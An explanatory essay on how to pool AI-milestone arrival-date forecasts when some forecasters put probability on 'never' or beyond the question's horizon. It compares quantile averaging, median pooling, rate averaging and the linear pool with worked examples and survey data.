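# How to pool arrival-date forecasts when some forecasters say "never" or "later than you asked"

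## What it means for a date forecast to include "never"

A date forecast assigns probabilities to the possible dates of an event. Such forecasts are common for milestones in artificial intelligence, such as the first machine that can do any job a person can do. Researchers collect them in surveys, and forecasting platforms collect them from volunteers. Whoever publishes the results usually reduces a group's answers to the year by which the group gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. This requires pooling, which means combining many people's forecasts into one. Pooling is fairly routine when everyone agrees that the event will happen and they differ only about when. It is much less routine when some forecasters think the event may never happen, or put some of their probability after the last date the question covered, such as 2100, because their forecasts then lack some of the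 dates that the usual formulas need.

A forecaster's cumulative curve, F(t), is the probability they give to the milestone having arrived by time t. Suppose that in 2026 someone gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2065. The curve through these points can only rise or stay level, because a milestone that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2065. A quantile is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches a stated level. This forecaster's 10% quantile is 2030, and their 50% quantile, or median, is 2040. If the curve eventually approaches 100%, every level below 100% has a date.

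A more doubtful forecaster might give 10% by about 2043, 20% by 2066 and 30% by 2106, after which the curve rises towards 40% without ever passing it. The other 60% is the probability that the milestone never arrives, which is the forecaster's never mass. This forecast has a 10% date, but it has no median, the date by which the odds are even, because the curve never reaches 50%. The forecast is still complete, and one could place bets with it. In general, a forecaster with never mass p has a date for every level below 1 − p and none for any level above it.

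Statisticians call such a curve defective, or improper. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026), in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, apply the word to any F(t) that stays below 1 however large t gets. The shortfall is the probability that the waiting time is infinite. They give as an example a mixture model that Berkson and Gage published in 1952, where the shortfall goes by the name of "cure fraction" (think of the patients who never relapse). In the terms of date forecasts the model is

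F(t) = (1 − p) × G(t)

where p is the never mass and G(t) is the conditional forecast, meaning the forecaster's curve given that the milestone does arrive, rescaled to total 100%. Vila and colleagues regard the label "improper" as a matter of terminology, since the probabilities add up to 100% again as soon as infinity counts as one more outcome on the date axis. On that reading the doubtful forecaster does have a median, and it is "never". That is correct, and no help to anyone who has to average it with 2040.

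Researchers often can't see how much never mass a forecaster has in mind, because most questions stop at some date. The last date that a question or answer format covers is its horizon. Beyond-horizon mass is probability placed after the horizon without being split between late dates and never, and a forecast that has some is censored. With a horizon at 2100, the doubtful forecaster's answer becomes 29% by 2100 and 71% after it. A reader couldn't tell from that answer that 11 of the 71 points are for late arrivals and 60 are for never (own arithmetic).

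### Where the missing probability comes from

Forecasters give arrival a total probability below 100% for largely unrelated reasons. Their reasons matter because the wording of a question can rule out some of them but not others.

The plainest meaning of "never" is that the milestone cannot be reached at all. At the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 50 of 123 voters chose "Never" when asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that result alongside Müller and Bostrom's own poll from 2012 and 2013, in which 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" on a list of research approaches to human-level machines.

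A milestone can also be possible but never arrive because something prevents it, such as a war, a pandemic, a law or a treaty. Samotsvety (2023), a team of forecasters whose track record is mostly in geopolitics and technology, collected dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from eight people. Two of them wrote "N/A" for the year by which AGI would have a 90% probability of having arrived. In footnotes, they put the chance of AGI *ever* arriving at 80% to 90% and attributed the rest to catastrophes. One of them added that such risks rise as more advanced AI comes into use, for instance in nuclear command and control, so in this forecaster's view progress towards AGI itself raises the chance of never reaching it. The two are hardly sceptics about the technology, since their medians, 2034 and 2035, are the earliest of the eight.

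Some of the missing probability is on dates after the question's cutoff, not on "never". Someone who gives 10% within 50 years may expect the milestone in 80 years or in 800, but a question that ends at 50 years gives them no way to say so.

Lastly, the machines may exist, but the people with the authority to decide whether they meet the definition may never agree that they do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercial system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave 80%. The remaining 20% has to cover AGI after 2100,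 no AGI ever, a system that can do the work but costs too much to qualify, and a qualifying system that the panel fails to agree on. In an earlier tournament, the milestone depended on one person. As Hadshar reports, forecasters in 2022 gave probabilities for the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists, and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests) arrived at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The remaining quarter includes the possibility that AGI exists by 2100 but Bostrom disagrees. Samotsvety saw the same difficulty in its own definition, a Turing test with hostile judges, who might still be able to identify a machine long after it had become enormously capable. It told its forecasters to answer in the spirit of the definition.

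Many questions include a condition that rules out some of the reasons for answering "never". Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This excludes wars and collapses but not impossibility, late arrival or disputes over the definition, so a respondent who accepts the condition can still answer "never". I am unsure whether it also excludes a ban, though this may have been clearer to the people who wrote the condition into their questions.

 

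A worldwide halt to AI research would disrupt science, but a respondent who would welcome the halt may not consider it "negative". In a 2011 conference survey, Sandberg and Bostrom used a narrower condition, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", which does not exclude bans. The forecasters behind the AI Futures model use the broadest condition. Their dates in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", which excludes bans and voluntary slowdowns as well as catastrophes.

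A condition can also apply to one question but not to a related one. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report a large survey by the research group AI Impacts in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They put the no-disruption clause before their questions on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), where machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, but left it off the questions on full automation of labor (FAOL), where machines do the same for every occupation. They list expected disruption among the possible causes of the roughly 70-year gap between the two results.

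The effect on a single forecast can be large. Suppose the doubtful forecaster's 60% for "never" consists of 35 points for "impossible" and 25 points for catastrophe. Excluding catastrophes leaves 75 points, 40 of them on arrival, so the total probability of arrival rises from 40% to 53%. The forecast now has a median, 160 years out (own arithmetic), even though the forecaster's beliefs have not changed.

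### What each kind of answer reveals

Some surveys fix the probabilities, usually at 10%, 50% and 90%, and ask for a date for each, sometimes with a "never" box beside it, as in Müller and Bostrom's poll. A "never" at the 90% level means only that the forecaster's probability of arrival does not reach 90% by any date. If the same person gave a year for 50%, their probability of "never" could be anything from 10% to nearly 50%.

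Other surveys fix the years and ask for probabilities. A probability for a fixed year carries no information about later years. Samotsvety asked its members both ways, and two of the eight gave identical probabilities for 2050 (65%) and 2100 (80%). But for the year of 90% probability, one wrote 2250 and the other wrote "N/A". Even the "N/A" would have been hard to interpret without its footnote, and large surveys rarely include footnotes from respondents. The footnote gave a probability of 80% to 90% for arrival at any date. Since 80 points fall by 2100, at most 10 fall on later dates and between 10 and 20 on never (own arithmetic).

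Forecasters can put most of their probability after the last year a question asks about. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. When respondents were asked for the probability of full automation of labor (FAOL) within 50 years, the median answer was 10%, so at least half of them gave 90% or more to "later" or "never".

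An open-ended last bin combines people who expect a late arrival with people who expect none. When Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s about machines with adult human intelligence, the last category on his graph was "more than 50 years", at 25%. The organisers of the AI@50 conference offered "More than 50 years" and "Never" as separate answers. Each got 41% on a question about simulating every aspect of intelligence, but the figures were 40% and 14% on a question about understanding the architecture of the brain well enough to simulate human thought. These are shares of a crowd rather than parts of one person's probability, but they suggest that no standard ratio is likely to work for dividing an open bin.

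On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, each individual forecast also combines "never" with "later than the range". When the site first allowed date ranges with an open end, Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* explained that on a question about supersonic transport, every date after 2030 would earn the same points and "can be considered 'never'". Forecasters could not enter the out-of-range percentage directly. The site calculated it from the part of their bell-shaped curve that extended past the end of the range, so a person who was confident of an early date but also gave 10% to never could not enter that forecast. The platform expected a later update to allow it. Metaculus' *Question writing* advises question authors to leave a bound open if there is even a small chance of a value outside it.

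The effect of merging "late" and "never" depends on how far away the horizon is and how much probability lies past it. In August 2025, the community forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032 and 1.4% in its last bin, "after 2199". The median is the same however that 1.4% is divided between "late" and "never".

A survey can also ask separately whether an event will happen and when it will happen if it does, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Alongside the 80% for AGI before 2100, the median expert gave 2050 as the median year if that happens. People who quote the 2050 figure can easily leave out the condition. For a forecaster who held both numbers, 2050 would be the year by which the cumulative probability of AGI reached 40%, half of 80%.

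### Three forecasters

Three forecasts simple enough to work by hand can show how far each treatment moves a pooled median. Forecaster A is sure that the milestone will arrive, B gives a 10% probability that it never will, and C, the doubtful forecaster from before, gives 60%. Given arrival, each forecaster's waiting time is exponential with median m, in years from today, so the conditional probability that the milestone has not yet arrived halves every m years. The conditional probability of arrival by time t is therefore G(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), and multiplying it by 1 − p, where p is the probability of "never", gives each forecaster's full curve.

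| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mass | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Median, given arrival | 5 years | 15 years | 40 years |
| F(t) | 1 − 2^(−t/5) | 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−t/15)) | 0.4 × (1 − 2^(−t/40)) |
| 10% date | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 16.6 years |
| 50% date (median) | 5 years | 17.5 years | none |
| 90% date | 16.6 years | none | none |
| Arrival within 10 years | 75% | 33% | 6% |
| Arrival within 50 years | 99.9% | 81% | 23% |

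I calculated these figures myself. B's median is the time t at which 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−t/15)) equals 0.5. The bracket must then equal 0.556, which happens at 17.5 years, so B's probability of "never" moves the median only two and a half years past the conditional median of 15. C has no median because the bracket would have to equal 1.25, and it can't exceed 1. B has no 90% date because its curve approaches 90% without reaching it.

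The example uses an exponential shape for convenience, although this makes the first year the most likely, which few people would believe of a hard milestone. The example also gives the highest probability of "never" to the person with the latest dates. Real groups need not follow that pattern, as the two Samotsvety forecasters with early medians show.

There are two obvious ways to average these curves. One is to work down the probability axis: pick a year, average the three probabilities for it, and repeat for every year. At ten years the average of 75%, 33% and 6% is 38%. This is probability averaging, also known as the linear pool. The other is to work along the date axis: pick a probability level and average the three dates. At the 10% level, 0.8, 2.5 and 16.6 years average to 6.6 years. This is quantile averaging, or Vincentization, a name that the review *Forecast combinations* (2022)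 connects with a paper by Vincent from 1912. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the two vertical and horizontal averaging, and for k forecasters their formulas are

vertical: F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + F_k(t)] / k

horizontal: t(q) = [t₁(q) + … + t_k(q)] / k

where t(q) is the date at which a curve reaches level q. They point out that the horizontal formula fails when part of someone's curve is flat, since a flat stretch offers a whole range of dates for one level. Never mass causes the opposite trouble. At the 50% level A supplies 5 years, B supplies 17.5, and C supplies nothing to put in the sum. The 90% column in Samotsvety's table has two such gaps, and the mean published beneath it, 2164, is the average of the six years that remain (own arithmetic).

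## Why averaging dates breaks down

The natural entry for C's missing median is infinity, since a milestone that never arrives takes longer than any number of years. Once infinity counts as a date, quantile averaging with weights is

t(q) = w₁t₁(q) + … + w_k t_k(q)

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. With equal weights, the pooled median of A, B and C is (5 + 17.5 + ∞)/3, which is infinite.

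Giving C a smaller weight does not help, because any positive fraction of infinity is still infinity. Suppose C gets a weight of 1% and A and B split the other 99%. The pooled 39% date is then 10 years away and the 39.9% date is less than 12 years away, but there is no 40% date (own arithmetic).

The sum is finite only where every forecaster has a date, so the pooled curve stops at the lowest total probability of arrival in the group, which here is C's 40%. The pool's never mass is therefore 60%, the largest of any member, although the average of the three is only 23%. Adding a thousand forecasters who are certain of arrival would not change this, because the most doubtful member alone sets the limit.

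C also has most of the influence below the limit. With equal weights, the pooled 30% date is 30 years away and the pooled 39% date is 76 years away. At the 30% level, C contributes 80 of the 91 years in the sum.

The rule explains why Samotsvety's table has gaps only in the 90% column. All eight forecasters gave arrival a total probability above 50%, so all eight had a median to average. A group can therefore publish a sound average at one level and have none at another.

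If C's conditional median stays at 40 years and only C's probability of "never" changes, the pooled median is 21 years at 0%, 42 years at 40% and 83 years at 49%, and at 50% there is no finite pooled median (own arithmetic). The pooled median grows without limit as C approaches 50%, but it rises by only about 44 years each time C's distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of ten. At the precision at which people state probabilities, it therefore seems to jump from 83 years to "never".

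Moving C from 49% to 51% changes the average of the three forecasters' probabilities by less than 0.7 percentage points at any date. I doubt anyone can tell 49% from 51% in their own beliefs about whether a machine will ever do every job, yet the group's headline forecast depends on that difference.

Very late finite dates distort the average nearly as much as "never" does, so banning "never" would not fix the problem. Suppose C is sure the milestone will arrive but puts the median at 1,000 years. The pooled median is then 341 years, or 3,341 if C's median is 10,000 years (own arithmetic). Early forecasts can't offset this, because a waiting time can't go below zero. If A became convinced that the milestone would arrive tomorrow, the pooled median would fall by less than two years.

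Adamczewski ran into exactly this asymmetry in the 2023 AI Impacts data. These are the raw answers, in years, from respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities:

| Milestone and level | Mean | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 41 | 5 | 20 |
| HLMI, 50% | 1,310 | 20 | 50 |
| HLMI, 90% | 457,000 | 50 | 100 |
| FAOL, 10% | 508,000 | 40 | 100 |
| FAOL, 50% | 784,000 | 70 | 200 |
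| FAOL, 90% | 1,010,000 | 100 | 500 |

In five of the six rows, the mean is more than ten times the 85th percentile. A few enormous answers can cause this, since in a group of 1,000, one answer of a million years adds 1,000 years to the mean. Some respondents who gave such answers may have meant "never", but whether they did makes little difference to the mean. The other half of the sample gave probabilities for fixed years, and their mean probability of FAOL within 50 years was 25%. Among those asked for years instead, the mean date for a 10% probability of FAOL was half a million years away. The two ways of asking are known to produce different answers, but not on that scale. Adamczewski concluded that averaging the years would put any probability of the event "essentially infinitely many years away".

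### What date averaging does well

Psychologists averaged quantiles to combine the reaction times of several people, or of one person who gets faster with practice. Pooling a fast set of times with a slow set can produce a distribution with two peaks, even though each set has only one. Averaging the times at each percentile avoids this. Sternberg (2023), in *Combining reaction-time distributions to conserve shape*, attributes the name "Vincentizing" to Ratcliff, who in 1979 used it for a slightly different method, averaging the means of successive bins of reaction times. The name now covers both methods, and both were applied to recorded times, which were all finite.

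Quantile averaging is attractive because it preserves shape. Suppose the forecasters' curves differ only in where they start and how far they stretch along the date axis. Each person's dates are then tᵢ(q) = aᵢ + bᵢ × s(q), where s(q) is the shape they share. Averaging gives the average a plus the average b times s(q), which has the same shape. *Vincentization Revisited* (Genest, 1992) showed that no other rule that combines dates level by level preserves shape in this way, according to *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021). In the running example, the three conditional forecasts are all exponential, so averaging their dates gives another exponential, with a median of 20 years.

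This fails when forecasters have different never masses. Stretching a curve along the date axis changes its dates but not the height at which it levels off, so stretching cannot turn A's curve, which approaches 100%, into C's, which approaches 40%. If A, B and C all had a never mass of 10%, quantile averaging would work well. The pool would keep the exponential shape and the 10% never mass, with a median of 23.4 years (own arithmetic).

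The other main argument is that averaging quantiles gives a narrower distribution, which forecasters call sharper, than averaging probabilities. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) found in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the two averages have the same mean but the quantile average always has the lower variance. For the three conditional forecasts, both pools have a mean of 28.9 years, but the standard deviation is 28.9 years for the quantile average and about 42 for the probability average (own arithmetic).

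These results depend on assumptions that a defective curve doesn't meet. Taylor and Meng, who restate and extend them, assume continuous outcomes and strictly monotonic curves. Fakoor and colleagues define the outcome as a real number, which infinity is not, and they state the result on sharpness in terms of moments, the expected values of powers of the outcome. If a forecaster gives even 1% to "never", their expected waiting time is infinite. The theorem on equal means then reduces to "infinity equals infinity", and the variance is undefined.

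A forecast can have an infinite mean even if it puts no probability on "never". Suppose someone's probability of still waiting after t years is 10/(10 + t). The median is 10 years and every percentile below the 100th has a date, but the probability of still waiting falls so slowly that the mean is infinite. Theorems about means and variances don't help with a group of such forecasts, but one can still average their medians. Putting probability on "never" causes a worse problem, because some percentiles below the 100th then have no date.

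Fakoor and colleagues prove that quantile averaging of two forecasts, under a condition on their shape, produces a thinner late tail than the thicker of the two original tails. A forecaster with a long but finite tail therefore loses some influence over the pool's tail, whereas a forecaster who puts a large probability on "never" passes all of that probability on to the pool.

Evidence on the accuracy of quantile averaging is mixed even where the method does apply. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested it on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and it beat the average of the probabilities both when that average was overconfident and when it was underconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, found much worse results in 49 studies of expert judgment. The quantile averages were the most informative of the combinations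 he compared, but the true values fell outside their ranges too often. A standard test would reject their statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, and at the 0.1% level in 15. Fakoor and colleagues note that sharpness is good only if it does not reduce calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. I would not be very confident that either result applies to AI dates. Inflation always comes out as some number, so the survey data can't be used to test how well the method handles "never".

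### Taking the median of the dates

The simplest fix is to take the middle date at each probability level instead of the mean. The three medians are 5 years, 17.5 years and infinity, so the middle one is 17.5 years. The result would be the same however large the largest date was. It stays finite as long as fewer than half of the forecasters give an infinite date at that level, and the pooled curve stops at the middle forecaster's total probability of arrival rather than the lowest.

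In the running example, B is in the middle at every level, so the pooled curve is B's and stops at 90%. The other two forecasts hardly affect it. C could go from 60% to 100% on "never", or A's median could move from 5 years to 17, and the pooled median would stay the same. The sensitivity at 50% remains, but it now depends on B's forecast. If B's probability of "never" rose from 10% to 49%, the pooled median would move to 85 years, and at 51% there would be no pooled median (own arithmetic).

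The median of the years was the only date-axis method Adamczewski could apply to the AI Impacts survey. He then noticed that it gives the same curve as the median of the respondents' *probabilities* at each year. He thought this was probably a theorem but had neither written nor found a proof, so he asked readers for one. Hora and colleagues (2013) had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that the two methods are equivalent "under certain conditions". Taylor and Meng prove the equivalence for an odd number of strictly increasing curves and extend it to medians taken along a slanted line.

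The proof also covers forecasts that put some probability on "never". Take an odd number of forecasters, say 2k + 1, and let each person's date for level q be the first date at which their curve reaches q, or infinity if it never does.

1. A forecaster's date for level q is no later than t exactly when their probability of arrival by t is at least q.
2. The middle date is no later than t exactly when at least k + 1 of the dates are no later than t.
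3. By step 1, that happens exactly when at least k + 1 of the probabilities at t are at least q, which means that the middle probability at t is at least q.

So the middle date for level q is the first date at which the middle probability reaches q, and the two curves are the same. This holds as long as the forecasters' curves never fall and include any jump on the day it happens. The curves don't have to be smooth, rise strictly or reach 100%.

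With an even number of forecasters, the usual median is the average of the two middle values, so the problem with averaging returns. If A and C are the only forecasters, their median on the date axis is the average of 5 years and infinity, so there is no pooled median. On the probability axis, it is the average of their two curves, which reaches 50% after 16.6 years, when A's probability is 90% and C's is 10% (own arithmetic). One fix is to use the earlier of the two middle dates and the higher of the two middle probabilities. The proof then works with "at least k + 1" changed to "at least k" out of 2k. In a large survey, the two middle answers are usually close together, and the choice hardly matters.

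If forecasters split into two camps, a few changes of mind can move the median from one camp to the other. Adamczewski's histograms for full automation of labor by 2080 and by 2100 show such a split, with one cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%.

He also compared the median with the mean of the probabilities for six milestones, from truck driving to full automation of labor. In every case the median is lower than the mean for early dates and higher for late ones. For full automation by 2040, most respondents give very low probabilities, but a minority give high ones that pull the mean up. By 2500 most are nearly certain it will have happened, but a minority still doubt it and pull the mean down. The median is largely unaffected by either minority, which is a serious loss for a reader who wants to know how much the group doubts that the milestone will arrive at all. Adamczewski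 rated his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low" and said he chose it mainly because the two axes agree.

For ordinary quantities too, the review *Forecast combinations* finds little consensus on whether the mean or the median of single-number forecasts is more accurate. It cites studies in favor of each and one that found no significant difference. Hora and colleagues do report that when experts are independent and well calibrated, the median is better calibrated than the mean of the probabilities. But AI forecasters read the same papers and each other's forecasts, so they seem unlikely to be independent.

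### Averaging rates, trimming and tilting

Another way to deal with infinity is to average rates instead of dates. A waiting time of T years becomes a rate of 1/T per year, and "never" becomes a rate of zero, which can be averaged like any other number. The three rates are 1/5, 1/17.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.0857, which converts back to 11.7 years. This is the harmonic mean of the waiting times.

| Rule | 10% date | 30% date | 50% date | 90% date | Curve levels off at |
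|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of dates | 6.6 years | 30.4 years | none | none | 40% |
| Median of dates | 2.5 years | 8.8 years | 17.5 years | none | 90% |
| Mean of rates | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 11.7 years | 49.8 years | 100% |

Averaging rates, shown in the last column, fails in the opposite way to averaging dates, because the pool takes its total probability of arrival from the least doubtful forecaster. A is certain of arrival, so the pooled curve rises to 100%, and the probability that B and C gave to "never" is lost. The earliest forecast also dominates the pooled date. With n equally weighted forecasters, the pooled date can't be later than n times the earliest one. A's 5 years therefore cap the pooled median at 15 years, even if B and C both rule the milestone out. If A said one year, the pooled median would be less than three years. These calculations are our own.

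Averaging rates also gives different answers depending on the starting point. Counting from ten years ago, the three medians are 15 years, 27.5 years and infinity. Averaging those rates gives 29.1 years, which is 19.1 years from today, compared with 11.7 when counting from today (own arithmetic). The ordinary mean gives the same date from any starting point, because moving the starting point changes every forecast by the same amount. An AI milestone has no obvious starting year, so I can't see a principled way to choose between the two answers.

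The geometric mean, which multiplies the n dates and takes the nth root, only partly solves the problem. It reduces the effect of large finite numbers. With 1,000 years in C's place, the pooled median is 44 years, compared with 341 using the arithmetic mean. But one infinite date still makes the product infinite, one answer of zero years makes it zero, and having both in the group makes it undefined. Adamczewski rejected the geometric mean of years for the AI Impacts data because of numerical and conceptual problems.

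A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the earliest and latest answers before averaging. *Forecast combinations* describes trimmed means as appealing when individual forecasts vary a lot, but here they work only if the trim removes every infinite answer. Suppose 12 out of 100 people have no median date. A 10% trim at each end removes ten of them, and the remaining two make the average infinite. A 15% trim is enough at the 50% level but may fail at the 90% level, where more people will have no date. A trim large enough for every level moves the trimmed mean closer to the median. Winsorizing, which replaces the extreme answers with the nearest remaining ones, has the same limitation.

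Dropping only the infinite answers at each probability level can give a higher probability an earlier date than a lower one, which makes no sense. The average of the six remaining years in Samotsvety's 90% column in effect drops answers this way. In the running example, the pooled 39% date is 76 years away, with C included. At 40%, C has no date and drops out, and the average of A and B is 8 years (own arithmetic). The group would then reach 40% some 68 years before it reached 39%.

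Removing people because of their answers also involves an implicit judgment about those answers. The curators of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which pooled forecasts of U.S. deaths, left out teams whose numbers were clearly unrealistic, Taylor and Meng report. The curators could compare those numbers with recent death counts. Researchers running a survey could exclude "never" on the same grounds only if they already knew that the milestone would arrive.

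Taylor and Meng propose angular averaging, which averages along slanted lines that fall from left to right instead of averaging horizontally or vertically. Each line crosses each forecaster's curve at one point, and the pooled curve goes through the average of those points. Taylor and Meng assume that every curve reaches 100%, but the method also works for C. A falling line always meets a rising or level curve, so every crossing has a finite date. The pooled curve levels off at 77%, the average of the three total probabilities of arrival.

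The pooled median depends on the slope of the lines. It is 23 years if the lines fall by 100 percentage points over 50 years, and 50 years if they fall that far over 500 years (own arithmetic). Steeper lines bring it down towards 17 years, the value for vertical lines, where the method becomes an average of probabilities. Taylor and Meng recommend choosing the slope from past data, but there are none for a milestone that has never arrived.

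## Averaging probabilities year by year

Vertical averaging gets past C's missing median because every forecaster, C included, has a probability for every year.

To see what happens to "never", cut the date line into years and add one more box after the last of them, labelled "never". Each forecaster spreads 100% over the boxes. The group's probability for a box is the weighted average of the members' probabilities for it, with positive weights that add up to 1. This is the linear pool, which Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace to a 1961 paper by Stone "or even Laplace". Adding up the boxes as far as date t gives the pooled curve, and the last box gives the pooled never mass:

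F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + … + w_kF_k(t)

p = w₁p₁ + … + w_kp_k

The group's never mass is therefore the weighted average of the members' never masses. For A, B and C with equal weights, it is (0% + 10% + 60%)/3, or 23%, so the pooled curve levels off at 77%.

A pooled median exists if and only if the average total probability of arrival reaches 50%. If the curves only approach their totals, as exponential ones do, the average must exceed 50%. With quantile averaging, the lowest total in the group must meet the same threshold, so C alone could leave that pool without a median.

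The condition applies at other levels too. In Samotsvety's table, six forecasters gave a year for 90%, so each put the total probability of arrival at 90% or more. The two who wrote "N/A" put it between 80% and 90%. The average total is therefore between 87.5% and 97.5% (own arithmetic), so the published answers aren't enough to tell whether averaging the probabilities would produce a 90% date for the group.

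To find the pooled median of the running example, look for the year in which the three probabilities add up to 150%:

(1 − 2^(−t/5)) + 0.9 × (1 − 2^(−t/15)) + 0.4 × (1 − 2^(−t/40)) = 1.5

Moving the constants to one side leaves

2^(−t/5) + 0.9 × 2^(−t/15) + 0.4 × 2^(−t/40) = 0.8

Trial and error solves this quickly, since no formula does. The left side is 0.88 at 15 years, 0.70 at 20 years, 0.803 at 17 years and 0.799 at 17.1 years, so the median is about 17.1 years. By then A's probability of arrival is 91%, B's is 49% and C's is 10% (own arithmetic).

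C's probability of "never" has only a modest effect on the pooled median. Raising it from 0% to 100% would move the median from 14.0 to 20.8 years. Raising it from 49% to 51%, which left no finite median under quantile averaging, delays the median here by about six weeks (own arithmetic).

Dietrich and List give a reason to prefer this rule that is especially strong for "never". They describe a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, about pooling rules that meet two requirements. The first is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second is that if all members hold the same opinions, the group holds them too. With three or more possible outcomes, the only rules that meet both requirements are weighted averages with the same weights for every event. McConway also proved that the first requirement is equivalent to requiring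 that the pooled probabilities stay the same when someone adds events to the list or removes them.

With averaging, a survey can split "not by 2050" into "later" and "never" without changing the group's probability of arrival by 2050. Other pooling rules don't guarantee this. Suppose two forecasters both give 50% to arrival by 2050, but one splits the rest into 40% for later and 10% for never, and the other does the reverse. Geometric pooling multiplies the two probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results to total 100%. If the only outcomes are "by 2050" and "not by 2050", the pooled probability of arrival by 2050 is 50%. If "later" and "never" are separate outcomes, the unscaled figures are 50%, 20% and 20%, and rescaling raises the 50% to 56% (own arithmetic). The increase comes entirely from the forecasters' disagreement about what happens after 2050.

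A group might want to give more weight to engineers on the date and more to historians on the chance of a war or a ban that prevents arrival, but the theorem rules this out. Dietrich and List point out that using different weights for different events can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If A has 80% of the weight on "arrives" and C has 80% of it on "never", the pooled probabilities are 88% and 48%, a total of 136% (own arithmetic).

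### How hard a flat "never" pulls

Suppose that people who rule the milestone out altogether hold a share w of the weight, and let H(t) be the pooled curve of everyone else. The doubters add nothing at any date, so the whole group's curve is (1 − w) × H(t). It reaches 50% when

H(t) = 0.5/(1 − w)

If forecasters who say a flat "never" hold 20% of the weight, the group's median is the date by which the others' average probability reaches 62.5%. If they hold half the weight, the others would have to reach 100%, so in practice there is no median. The limit is lower if the others also give "never" some probability. If they give it 10% on average, the median disappears once the flat "never" forecasters hold about 44% of the weight.

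How many years this adds depends on how steeply the other forecasters' curve is still rising. I calculated the last column of this table by assuming an exponential curve with a median of 20 years.

| Weight on a flat "never" | Level the others must reach | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20 years |
| 10% | 55.6% | 23 years |
| 20% | 62.5% | 28 years |
| 30% | 71.4% | 36 years |
| 40% | 83.3% | 52 years |
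| 45% | 90.9% | 69 years |
| 50% | 100% | none |

People who are sure the milestone will arrive tomorrow move the group's median earlier. If they hold 20% of the weight, the group's median is the others' 37.5% date, which is as far below the others' median in percentage points as the 62.5% date is above it (12.5 points). The doubters' effect is larger in years because the curve flattens as it rises. Here the optimists bring the median forward by 6.4 years and the doubters delay it by 8.3 (own arithmetic).

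The pull can be much larger in a real group, where disagreement about the date makes the pooled curve very flat at the top. Every analysis of the AI Impacts survey before Adamczewski's fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, then averaged the probabilities year by year. When Adamczewski recalculated those pools for the 2023 survey, the HLMI curve reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The FAOL curve reached the same levels in 2051, 2110 and 2843.

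If three people who answer a flat "never" join for every five already in the pool, the newcomers hold 37.5% of the weight. The new pool then reaches 50% when the original pool reaches 80% (0.5/0.625), so the original 80% dates become the new medians. The HLMI median moves from 2047 to 2110 and the FAOL median from 2110 to 2843 (own arithmetic). That is a delay of 63 years for HLMI and more than 700 for FAOL, even though the two questions describe nearly the same machines.

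So with the linear pool, the sensitivity near 50% remains but depends on the make-up of the whole group, where one person in a hundred can move the doubters' share by only one percentage point. A headline date near the top of a flat curve can still move a lot, so the probability of arrival by a stated year is safer to publish. In the FAOL example, the three extra doubters per five respondents would cut the pooled probability for 2110 from 50% to 31%, a large but understandable change.

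### The objection that mixtures are too wide

The main technical complaint about the linear pool is that it makes good forecasts vaguer. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove a general version of this in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. For each event that has happened, their test takes the probability the forecast had given to its happening by that date. If a forecaster is calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many events, with a tenth below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. An even spread has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. When forecasts are too wide, too many of the probabilities fall near 0.5 and the variance is lower. Gneiting and Ranjan call such forecasts overdispersed.

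A linear pool's reading is the weighted average of its members' readings. The variance of an average can't exceed the largest variance among the things averaged, and it is strictly lower unless the members' readings always agree. So if every member's reading has a variance of exactly 1/12, the reading of a pool whose members sometimes disagree has a variance below 1/12, which means the pool is overdispersed.

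Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who shared some information and each had one piece that the others lacked. Over 500 test cases, the variances of the forecasters' readings were 0.081, 0.086 and 0.085, while the pool's was 0.066. The pool still predicted better than any of its members, with an average logarithmic score of −1.922 against −1.992 for the best individual (higher is better).

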